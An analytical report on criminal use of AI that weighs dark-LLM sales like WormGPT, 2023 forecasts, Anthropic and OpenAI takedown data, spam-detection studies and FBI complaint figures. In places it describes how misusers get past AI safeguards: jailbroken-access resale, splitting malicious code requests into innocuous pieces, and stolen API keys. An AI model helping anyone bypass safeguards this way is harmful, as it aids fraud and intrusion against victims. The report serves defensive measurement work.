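Europol's "dark LLM" seemed to arrive within three months. A user of Hack Forums, a site popular with beginners, had announced WormGPT in March 2023 and put it on sale in June as a chatbot for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It cost €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private version for €5,000. In *WormGPT*, a July post for SlashNext, Kelley (2023) described asking the chatbot for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". The post ends by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's product. News coverage of WormGPT spread around the world.

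The journalist Brian Krebs then found and interviewed the seller of WormGPT, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. Krebs on Security (2023) reported on 8 August that roughly 200 customers had paid. If all of them bought ordinary licences, the revenue was between €20,000 and €110,000, shared among several developers. WormGPT was built on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters that anyone could download for free. The seller said that WormGPT differed from other uncensored models, and from a jailbroken ChatGPT, only in having a large dataset behind it.

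By then WormGPT's developers had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, and were working on blocking the kind of email that had made it famous. The seller was still assuring forum members that its malware would get past most antivirus software. Sales stopped on the day Krebs published. In the closing announcement, the project blamed media attention and described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Some customers on the forums called it a scam. Sophos could not tell whether WormGPT had helped anyone carry out an attack.

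FraudGPT probably amounted to less than WormGPT. The security company Netenrich found it advertised in July 2023 at $200 a month or $1,700 a year. The Hacker News' *New AI Tool FraudGPT Emerges* (2023) repeats the seller's claims that it could write undetectable malware and had "more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews". But the seller had opened a Telegram channel only on 23 June, and 3,000 sales in about a month would have been fifteen times as many as WormGPT made with far more publicity. The Decoder's *FraudGPT can write phishing emails and develop malware* attributes the number to the seller's total trade on underground markets, which is much more plausible.

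Sancho and Ciancaglini found FraudGPT on sale for $90 a month on another Telegram channel, alongside DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. All four had disappeared from the channel by the end of August. They found promotional videos but no proof that any of the products worked. They suspected that the seller was passing customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. Such a service would not have been a new criminal AI, though it might still have been useful to a buyer who wanted anonymity.

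Sellers kept using the name WormGPT after the original product was gone. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Trend Micro still knew of only one real criminal language model, the original WormGPT, while services selling jailbroken access to ordinary chatbots were multiplying. Two new "WormGPTs" appeared on BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that the security company Cato Networks tested them and found that one ran on Mistral's Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok. Cato's Vitaly Simonovich called WormGPT "a recognizable brand" in TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*.

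Europol was soon proved right that people would sell dark LLMs, but these have not become a key business model, at least on the open forums. Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream, legitimate products. Someone forecasting criminal use from the advertisements of July 2023 would have expected specialised criminal models to improve each year, but the improvement came in commercial products that criminals could already use.

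### Too early, too impressed by novices, or overtaken?

The forecasters of 2023 were right to predict malware by novices but expected it too soon, and the same may yet prove true of self-rewriting malware. But criminals were already using fraud text and cloned voices by the time the warnings appeared. The British government thought automated intrusion unlikely by 2025, yet it began, in part, that summer.

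Most of the forecasts gave no date, so strictly they can't have been early. Check Point's "only a matter of time" came true about two and a half years later, when skilled criminals began using agents, but it would have been just as correct if that had happened in 2033. Although nothing in the wording was false, a reader in January 2023 would probably have expected something within months, and a security manager who bought new defences on that basis spent the money early.

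The charge that forecasters overestimated how much novices would gain is better supported. Check Point, Schneier, Europol, Cybersixgill and the British government all expected unskilled people to gain a great deal. FBI officials said attacks would need fewer people, less expertise and less time, according to Scripps News. Even Sancho and Ciancaglini, who saw no disruption, wrote that the bar to becoming a cybercriminal had been "tremendously lowered" and that anyone could now create malware without knowing how to code.

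Check Point wrote that many of the criminals using ChatGPT had "no development skills at all", but its own examples were weak evidence for this. The person who posted a data-stealing program on 29 December 2022 had shared other attack tools before and was teaching less skilled forum members. Another person, USDoD, posted an encryption script and said it was the first script they had ever written. Check Point noted that the script would need repairs before it could serve as ransomware. But USDoD already sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks. Experienced criminals who code badly seem likelier to benefit from a chatbot than complete beginners, because they already know what to do with a working program.

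The mistake probably came partly from inferring what beginners could do from what experts had done. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Security Concerns* reports that a researcher at the security company Forcepoint got ChatGPT to produce malware that 69 antivirus engines missed. He knew what to ask for and could judge the answers. In the same months, Mark Stockley of Malwarebytes found ChatGPT very bad at writing ransomware. Sophos found that actual beginners often couldn't get past the safeguards or understand the errors in their code.

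The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates are a serious point in the forecasts' favor, because they often didn't understand the systems they broke into. The prediction may eventually come true this way. But the group had stolen data on a large scale before, and it acted in 2026 with much better models than those of 2023.

The sceptics were right about intrusions for almost exactly two years, from August 2023 to the summer of 2025. They were right about video for only about six months, until the Arup theft. By July 2026, events had not clearly proved them wrong about novices.

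The sceptics wrote mostly about the present, so the idea is also wrong to assume that they expected little to change. Cantos and colleagues thought that generative AI could "significantly augment malicious operations in the future". They compared it to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made attack software that lets people with modest resources do more. Agentic offensive frameworks are close to what they described. Their article looks wrong if judged by its title alone, but someone who reads all of it might call it the best forecast of the year.

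### The predictions nobody remembers

People who judge the warnings of 2023 from memory will start with the famous ones. Suppose people made 100 predictions and 30 came true. If people now remember 60% of the hits and 20% of the misses, they recall 18 hits and 14 misses, and conclude that forecasters were right 56% of the time rather than 30%. If failures make better stories, people will underestimate the forecasters' accuracy instead. BlackBerry's 51% is easy to quote and mock, but few people have heard of the prediction in paragraph 6 of a British annex that criminals would adopt AI at the same speed as everyone else.

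The forecasts discussed here have a milder form of the same problem. They come from well-known organisations writing in English, and a company that looked at criminal forums in 2023 and found nothing had little reason to publish. The fraction that came true is therefore a poor base rate for the forecasts of 2026. A fairer test would be to choose the publishers first, collect every prediction they made in a given year, and only then look up the outcomes.

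Sorting by technique adds its own hindsight, because people now worry about malware and intrusion. Check Point's January 2023 post also has a few lines near the end about forum members who planned to sell AI-generated pictures on Etsy and put their names to e-books that ChatGPT had written. Nobody issued a warning about these schemes, but three years later Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made the most difference in low-profit schemes of this kind.

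## What banned accounts can and cannot show about growth

Checking the 2023 forecasts mostly meant looking for single cases, but measuring growth requires counts over time. AI companies' takedown disclosures are an obvious source. The most detailed is Anthropic's study of accounts it banned over a year, which found a steep rise in dangerous use. But Anthropic admits that better detection may have contributed, so the rise could reflect a change in what attackers did, better detection, or both.

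### How Anthropic chose the 832 accounts

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. It summarised what each account holder had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across all 14 tactics in ATT&CK at the time.

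Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned. Someone who spends weeks building an attack leaves much more detail than someone banned after three requests, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent users.

| What account holders used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
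| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Many of these figures describe what people wanted code to do, not what they did with it. For instance, Guru and colleagues counted an account in the fifth row if its holder used Claude to write code that could be hidden in this way. Likewise, the third row doesn't show that more than half of these people stole data from somebody's computer.

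### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- threat, up to 35 points, for clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person and efforts to avoid detection;
- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the product lets users automate it;
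- impact, up to 30 points, for actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose someone builds working malware but Anthropic finds no sign of a victim. With 28 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, the account scores 53 if Anthropic adds the parts and zero if it multiplies them. Adding makes sense because Anthropic wants to notice this person before there is a victim.

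The score is also a poor measure of harm. Guru and colleagues warn that scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The espionage group GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, which requires full marks for impact, although Anthropic could confirm few successful break-ins.

### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Chance is very unlikely to explain this 22.6-point gap. If each half contributed about 416 accounts, random variation would produce a gap of more than seven points only about one time in twenty.

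The rise in the share of higher-risk accounts can't show that the "number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing", though Guru and colleagues take it as a sign of that. If Anthropic had found 300 low-risk and 150 higher-risk accounts in the first half, then 100 low-risk and 128 higher-risk accounts in the second, the share would have risen just as much while both numbers fell.

Anthropic's ban totals don't show how fast AI-enabled hacking is growing, because they cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and have no separate figure for hacking. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Total wrongdoing is unlikely to have grown nearly eightfold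 in half a year, so much of the latest jump probably came from enforcement or from growth in the number of users.

The appeals support this suspicion. Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025, and about 11% in the first half of 2026. It may have been banning accounts more broadly, including more innocent users, although more lenient reviewers would also have raised the rate.

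The techniques changed much less than the risk scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and preparation was the main activity in both. Use shifted modestly from building tools to working inside networks. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, a rise of 8.9% would mean that a technique Anthropic recorded 100 times in the first half appeared about 109 times in the second, a difference that chance often produces. If they are percentage points, the shift is much larger.

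Guru and colleagues write that the growth in scores was concentrated among people who used Claude for harmful work such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting backdoors on web servers. Lateral movement alone can't explain the rise, because even if all 54 accounts that used it were from the second half, they would make up only 13% of the accounts in that half. Guru and colleagues also think the most dangerous attackers stand out by how they get agents to chain techniques together, which ATT&CK doesn't record. GTG-1002, for example, used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts.

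Similar behaviour may also have earned more points later in the year. Anthropic released more capable models during the study, and a model's ability to help counts towards vulnerability. Impact scores could also have risen because Anthropic can see the results when an agent runs an attack, but not when a chatbot writes a script. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, an average rise of six to nine points would produce the whole change from 33.5% to 56.1%.

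A more capable model does make its user more dangerous, so a rise of this kind would be real. But it would reflect changes in Anthropic's products rather than in criminals' methods. The choice of product seems to have mattered less. Using Claude Code adds more points than using the ordinary chat window, but the risk profiles of people who used only Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only chat.

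### How much detection would have to change

Better detection can explain the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above only if detection improved more for higher-risk accounts than for low-risk ones. If Anthropic had found twice as many accounts of every kind, that share would have stayed the same.

The calculation is easier with odds, the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one. Let H be the chance that a higher-risk account ends up in the study, and L the chance that a low-risk account does. Then:

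observed odds = true odds × (H / L)

The observed odds rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.335 / 0.665 = 0.50 in the first half to 0.561 / 0.439 = 1.28 in the second. If the true mix of attackers did not change, H / L must have risen by the same factor. For example, Anthropic might have caught and documented 20% of both kinds of account at first, and later 50% of the higher-risk ones but still 20% of the others.

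Smaller changes in detection would explain part of the rise. The table assumes that the first half of the sample had the right mix.

| Rise in H / L | True share at medium risk or above in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 1.25 times | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 46% |
| 2 times | 39% |
| 2.5 times | 34% |

A factor of 2.5 over six months could result from smaller changes in the three steps an account had to pass to enter the study. Something had to draw attention to the account, Anthropic had to investigate and ban it, and the record had to contain enough detail. If each step came to favour higher-risk accounts by 36%, the combined effect would be a factor of 2.5.

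The timing also makes a large effect more plausible. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, almost exactly at the midpoint of the study, and had exposed the extortion campaign run with Claude Code a few weeks earlier. Its investigators therefore knew what an agent-run intrusion looked like in the second half of the study. Long agent sessions also leave detailed records, which make techniques easier to identify.

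On the other hand, better automatic detection should also have caught more low-risk accounts, since crude requests for malware are presumably the easiest to recognise. And if Anthropic was already documenting more than about 40% of higher-risk accounts in the first half, a 2.5-fold increase in that share would have taken it past 100%. Changes in documentation could then explain the whole effect only if Anthropic also documented a smaller fraction of low-risk accounts than before.

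Nobody outside Anthropic knows these fractions, and Anthropic may not know them either. A factor of 1.5 seems plausible, while 2.5 requires nearly everything to have moved in the same direction. If 1.5 is about right, the true share rose from roughly a third to a little under a half, or by less if similar behaviour was also given more points. The study is therefore decent evidence that the people misusing Claude became more dangerous on average, but weak evidence of how quickly that happened.

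Evidence from criminal forums helps only a little. Hughes and colleagues saw cybercriminals take up Claude in 2026, mostly for generic coding. If Anthropic banned many of them, their accounts probably lowered the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or above. The number of criminals using AI can therefore grow quickly while the average risk score falls.

### OpenAI's reports seem to show the opposite

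*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) states that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, or about two a month. A network can be one malware developer with a few accounts or a scam company with several departments, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 832 accounts.

OpenAI's February 2025 report included the company's first published scam case, a romance fraud from Cambodia. The June 2025 report had ten cases. OpenAI's reports since then have contained less and less about hacking.

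| Report | Cases | Malware or intrusion cases |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten, including social engineering, influence campaigns, hacking and scams | Some |
| October 2025 | Malware and phishing, scams, state surveillance, two influence campaigns | Three |
| February 2026 | Two scams, one attempt to approach American officials and analysts, four influence campaigns | None |
| June 2026 | Two Chinese influence campaigns | None |
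| August 2026 | Scams from Cambodia and, separately, a Russian influence campaign | None |
| October 2026 | Russian and Iranian influence campaigns | None |

The 2026 rows draw on three OpenAI reports from that year, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and on two news articles, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). These rows are not a reliable time series, because OpenAI moved from publishing large collections of cases towards short reports on one or two campaigns, mostly political ones. That change is a more likely explanation for the drop in hacking cases than hackers giving up on ChatGPT just as they were becoming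 more dangerous on Claude.

The October 2025 report covers cybercrime in the most detail. OpenAI judged that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, and found no evidence that its models had given them new tactics or offensive capabilities. In one case, a Russian-speaking developer used several accounts to work on programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. In another case, a Chinese-language group sought help with phishing emails and with fixing its tools. OpenAI thought the group mainly wanted small gains in efficiency.

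OpenAI's judgement conflicts less with Anthropic's findings than it first appears to, because the two companies asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether attackers got anything they couldn't have found in public sources. Anthropic asks how much faster, more widely and more deeply AI lets them work. A criminal who uses AI to build a tool in an afternoon instead of a week has gained a lot of uplift but no novel capability. OpenAI also published its judgement a month before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, so it is little evidence about the agent-run thefts of 2026.

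### Why the two companies differ

Anthropic and OpenAI probably saw different activity mainly because their products differ. Claude Code appeared in 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study, so Anthropic could watch some intrusions as they happened. In the Russian-speaking developer's case, OpenAI saw requests for code, but nobody used its models to run the finished tools. If the same criminal used both companies' products, Anthropic might see a break-in while OpenAI saw only a programming question.

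The companies may also attract different offenders. Forum users who wanted help with coding turned to Claude in 2026, while many of OpenAI's published cases involve translation, conversation and social media posts. The difference could be real, but OpenAI may also find more influence campaigns because it has more investigators working on them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also used different categories. Anthropic used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, while OpenAI sorted requests into a separate set of AI-related categories that aren't in the catalogue, though it calls them the "LLM ATT&CK Framework". OpenAI put code for stealing browser passwords under "post-compromise activity", even though the developer was still building the tool. An analyst comparing the two companies' figures for work inside networks could easily mistake this difference in labelling for a difference in behaviour.

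### Attackers whom neither company sees

A ban stops only what the attacker was doing through that account. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a surveillance system in Mali that a consultant built with Claude. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. A criminal could likewise build a tool with the best commercial model and then run it with an open-weight one.

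The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude for this reason, so Anthropic's data probably understates what they do. That seems right about the level of misuse at any one time, but the data could either understate or overstate growth. If stricter safeguards drive skilled criminals to open-weight models, Anthropic's figures could fall while criminal use of AI rises. If criminals switch to Claude because it has become better than its rivals, the figures could rise even though no new criminals have started using AI.

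Mishcon de Reya also suggests that the fall in phishing came from attackers moving on to more serious uses. Some may have, but almost any model can now write a phishing email, so the people who stopped asking Claude for one could be using another model instead.

Stolen access can also make attackers harder to count. Anthropic found that the activist who attacked European political targets worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. At first, such activity appears to Anthropic to come from the key's legitimate owner. An attacker who often changes keys may look like many small users or never stand out.

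Resellers make attackers even harder to count, because one account can carry requests from many people. Guru and colleagues treat each of the 832 accounts as one actor, which is a reasonable simplification, but the number of attackers may differ. In ten days, the Chinese AI company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web. Some of its customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Anthropic also describes a criminal group that sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so a forum user who sincerely reports using Claude may be wrong.

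Neither company can estimate the number of undetected users from the ones it catches. OpenAI writes that a meaningful share of the activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that might be innocent, such as translating text or changing code. A careful criminal can stay in this zone for a long time. Careless or ambitious criminals are easier to find, which is another reason not to assume banned accounts are typical.

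Evidence of success is weakest for fraud. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Cambodian romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, which may have involved hundreds of targets at a time and brought in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't verify them, and staff reporting to a boss have reasons to exaggerate.

### What the companies could publish

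Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing data it probably already has, including the number of accounts in each half of the study, the three parts of the risk score separately, and how it found each account. If the threat part rose as much as the others, the improvement in Claude would not explain the change. If the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose just as steeply among those caught by detectors that stayed the same all year, better detection would not explain it either.

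In future years, the most useful step would be to keep one set of detection rules fixed and run it alongside the improved ones. The fixed set would catch a smaller share of attackers over time as they learned to avoid it, so a rise in the number caught would be strong evidence of growth, but a fall could mean either fewer attackers or better evasion. Checking random accounts would avoid this problem but require very large samples. If one account in 10,000 were malicious, a review of 100,000 random accounts would find about ten, too few to distinguish even a doubling from chance with much confidence. Checking a random sample of accounts that do security-related work would be more practical.

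Fixed rules matter more now than they did in 2025 because Anthropic is adjusting its detectors to look for the techniques associated with high scores in this study. The next group of banned accounts should therefore contain more lateral movement even if attackers don't change their behavior. Blocking could have the opposite effect, since Anthropic now stops some prohibited requests on its most capable models as users make them, and a blocked attacker may never reach the later steps. A forecaster who plans to compare the 6.5% figure with one from late 2027 needs to know how much of the change came from detection and how much from blocking.

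Each company could also help by reporting how many accounts it screened, flagged and investigated, and how many it banned for hacking or fraud specifically. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. It must therefore have some estimate of how often scammers use it, and publishing that number every six months would help forecasters more than the ratio does.

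The companies would also have to agree on whether to count people, accounts or networks, and whether to count code that someone wrote or commands that someone ran. They would need to name the version of ATT&CK they used, because 84.4% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used techniques from Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has since split.

European law already requires common templates for reporting on content moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies the company's templates, which cover only certain features of the Claude.ai website. A similar template for cyber misuse would have to include coding tools and API access, or it would miss most of the activity in the 832 accounts.

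## How much cybercrime now involves AI

Takedown disclosures from AI companies cover only criminals who used their products and were banned, so they can't show what share of cybercrime involves AI. Calculating that share requires a set of attacks collected whether or not they involved AI. Email filters, breach investigators and the FBI's complaint centre each have such a set. The share involving AI ranges from about half of all spam to 2% of complaints, largely because these sources measure different things.

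### AI-written email

The best measurement of AI use is for email. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, a form of email fraud.

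Columbia's Asaf Cidon said in Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals*, "we can only see the attack, but don't know how it was generated". The researchers therefore had to judge from the text. Some detectors of AI text learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others check how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Both kinds give a text a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text by mistake.

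These mistakes matter most when the true share is small. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, and AI wrote 5% of the emails. Out of 10,000 emails, the detector correctly flags 450 of the 500 that AI wrote and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 that people wrote. It reports a share of 9.25%, nearly double the truth, and people wrote more than half of the emails it flagged. In general:

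reported share = 0.90 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

| True share of AI text | Share the detector reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 9.25% |
| 14% | 16.9% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 51% | 48.4% |

The same detector overstates small shares and slightly understates large ones. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting 0.05 from the reported share and dividing the result by 0.85.

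The Barracuda study had a good way to estimate its false positive rate. According to KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*, the researchers assumed that people wrote all the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any that the detector flagged were probably mistakes. They tried three detection methods, which all showed a steady rise, and they call their estimates conservative because they used the most precise one.

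But the false-positive rate may have changed since 2022. If fraudsters who write their own emails have picked up chatbot phrasing, a detector will flag more of those emails. In the example above, if the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 8%, the reported share would rise from 9.25% to 12.1% without any additional AI text. An error of this size could explain a noticeable part of the 14% for business email fraud, but very little of the 51% for spam.

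The spam figure has a different weakness because it counts messages rather than senders. If one spammer in ten uses AI and sends ten times as many messages as each of the others, AI writes 53% of all spam. Something like this may well be happening, because the researchers found attackers using AI to produce several versions of the same message. The data also leave out any emails that got past Barracuda's filter.

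Some accounts of the study did not distinguish spam from fraud. The summary in the OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) gives the figure as over half of "all spam and malicious emails", although people still wrote most of the business email fraud. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its 2025 threat report that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. "Reportedly" suggests that ENISA was repeating somebody else's estimate. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Barracuda's data unless "AI-supported" covers much more than writing the text.

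The Barracuda estimates are 20 months old. If both shares had kept rising at their average pace since ChatGPT's release, AI would be writing about 86% of spam and 24% of business email fraud in December 2026. The 24% seems a reasonable guess, but the 86% is probably too high, since growth tends to slow as a share approaches its ceiling.

### Breaches "in an AI world"

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon collects the cases from sources including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. These breaches would be an excellent denominator for measuring how common AI use is, but the report's summary has no figure for the share in which the attacker used AI, and investigators can seldom tell whether an attacker did.

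Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, by whatever means, but many readers took this as the share of breaches involving AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described the 31% as starting with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world". Reuters published *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) the same day. Three days later, Thailand's national response team for cyber incidents published a summary, ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full headline links 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

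Verizon's data on attackers' use of AI, which it worked on with Anthropic, comes from a different population. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post by jcmunera (2026), reports that the data covers 793 banned actors, who presumably overlap heavily with the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues. The median actor used AI for 15 different techniques, which helps describe how attackers use AI but doesn't measure how many attackers use it.

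### What victims tell the FBI

The best public figures on losses come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and they account for $893 million (4.3%) of the reported losses.

A complaint qualifies for the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. It would therefore include a complaint about a fake fund advertised as using AI to trade, even if the fraudster typed every message by hand, and miss one from a victim who never suspected that a caller's voice was cloned.

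Errors of the second kind, where AI's involvement goes unreported, are probably far more common. The FBI compares the $632 million lost in AI-related investment complaints with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

Business email fraud gives a rough idea of how much AI use the FBI's complaint data misses. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this fraud (0.5%) mentioned AI, whereas Barracuda's data put AI's share of such emails at 14% or more. Most fraudulent emails fail and never lead to a complaint, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 25 times. Most victims probably didn't know whether AI had written the email. If AI-written emails caused 14% of the losses from this fraud, those losses would be about $430 million, compared with the FBI's figure of $30 million.

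Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice, get more attention, but victims reported just over $5 million in losses to them. Ransomware victims mentioned AI in 16 of 3,611 complaints and reported no losses in those 16. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is incomplete, covering only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

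Nobody can calculate a trend yet, because the FBI didn't label complaints as AI-related before 2025. The report for 2026 will allow a first comparison, but people now hear about AI so often that they will probably mention it more in their complaints. Part of any increase would therefore reflect greater awareness of AI rather than greater use of it by criminals.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

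The most widely repeated figure came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper by two researchers at MIT's business school and two employees of the company Safe Security. The paper attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". Its subtitle made a stronger claim: "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

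The count of 2,272 AI-enabled attacks out of 2,811 includes every attack by eight ransomware groups labelled as AI users, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74. Individual attacks were not checked for AI use. If one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of the group's attacks would count under this method.

The denominator is just as doubtful. Siegel and colleagues call the 2,811 attacks the total recorded, but the 2024 figures for just ten groups in another of the paper's tables add up to exactly 2,811. The ten are the eight supposed AI users plus Play and Medusa. So 80.83% seems to be the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks, with every other ransomware group left out. That table's heading labels all ten groups "AI Associated", which would make the share 100%.

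The paper gives one source for each of the eight groups. Four are general advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The title of the Akira source describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction. Only the title of the FunkSec source, a Check Point report, describes a group already using AI. FunkSec carried out 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks. Elsewhere, the paper presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

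The claim that 80 percent of ransomware attacks use AI spread for months before anyone prominent challenged it. MIT Sloan published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

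The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then called the paper "almost complete nonsense". He said the paper had no evidence for its claim that nearly every major ransomware group used AI, and that this was untrue of many groups he monitored. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he had laughed at the title and even harder at the method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable and do not depend on the 80% figure.

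This mistake is easy to repeat, even with better data. Google's chief analyst thinks we can assume that all threat actors now use AI in some capacity. If that is right, classifying attacks by who carried them out would attribute 100% of cybercrime to AI, including attacks in which AI played no part.

### Share and added harm

The harm AI adds to cybercrime is the difference between what criminals take with AI and what the same people would have taken without it. The share of cybercrime that involves AI doesn't measure this, even if the share is known exactly. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters steal $10,000 each without AI, or $10 million in total. If half of them start writing their messages with AI and steal the same amount as before, the AI share rises from zero to 50% and victims lose nothing extra. If instead only 20 adopt AI but each then steals five times as much, the share is 2% and losses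 rise by $800,000, or 8%.

The spam figures look more like the first case. The Barracuda study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Cidon thinks AI-written spam is nothing to worry about as long as it stays text.

Tests of phishing emails support this. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports an 11-month study of phishing inside a large organisation, with about 9,000 staff targeted. The AI-written emails worked about as well as those written by people, and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details, according to the summary in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026). A criminal who switches to AI would thus catch about as many people per email. The gain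 is in time, as it was in IBM's 2023 test. The time saved would lead to more harm if the criminal had been limited by the work of writing good emails, but not if the limit was a shortage of bank accounts to receive the money.

The FBI's figures also allow a comparison of losses per complaint.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
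| All complaints | 22,364 | $39,900 | $20,300 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Romance fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $18,200 | $14,600 |

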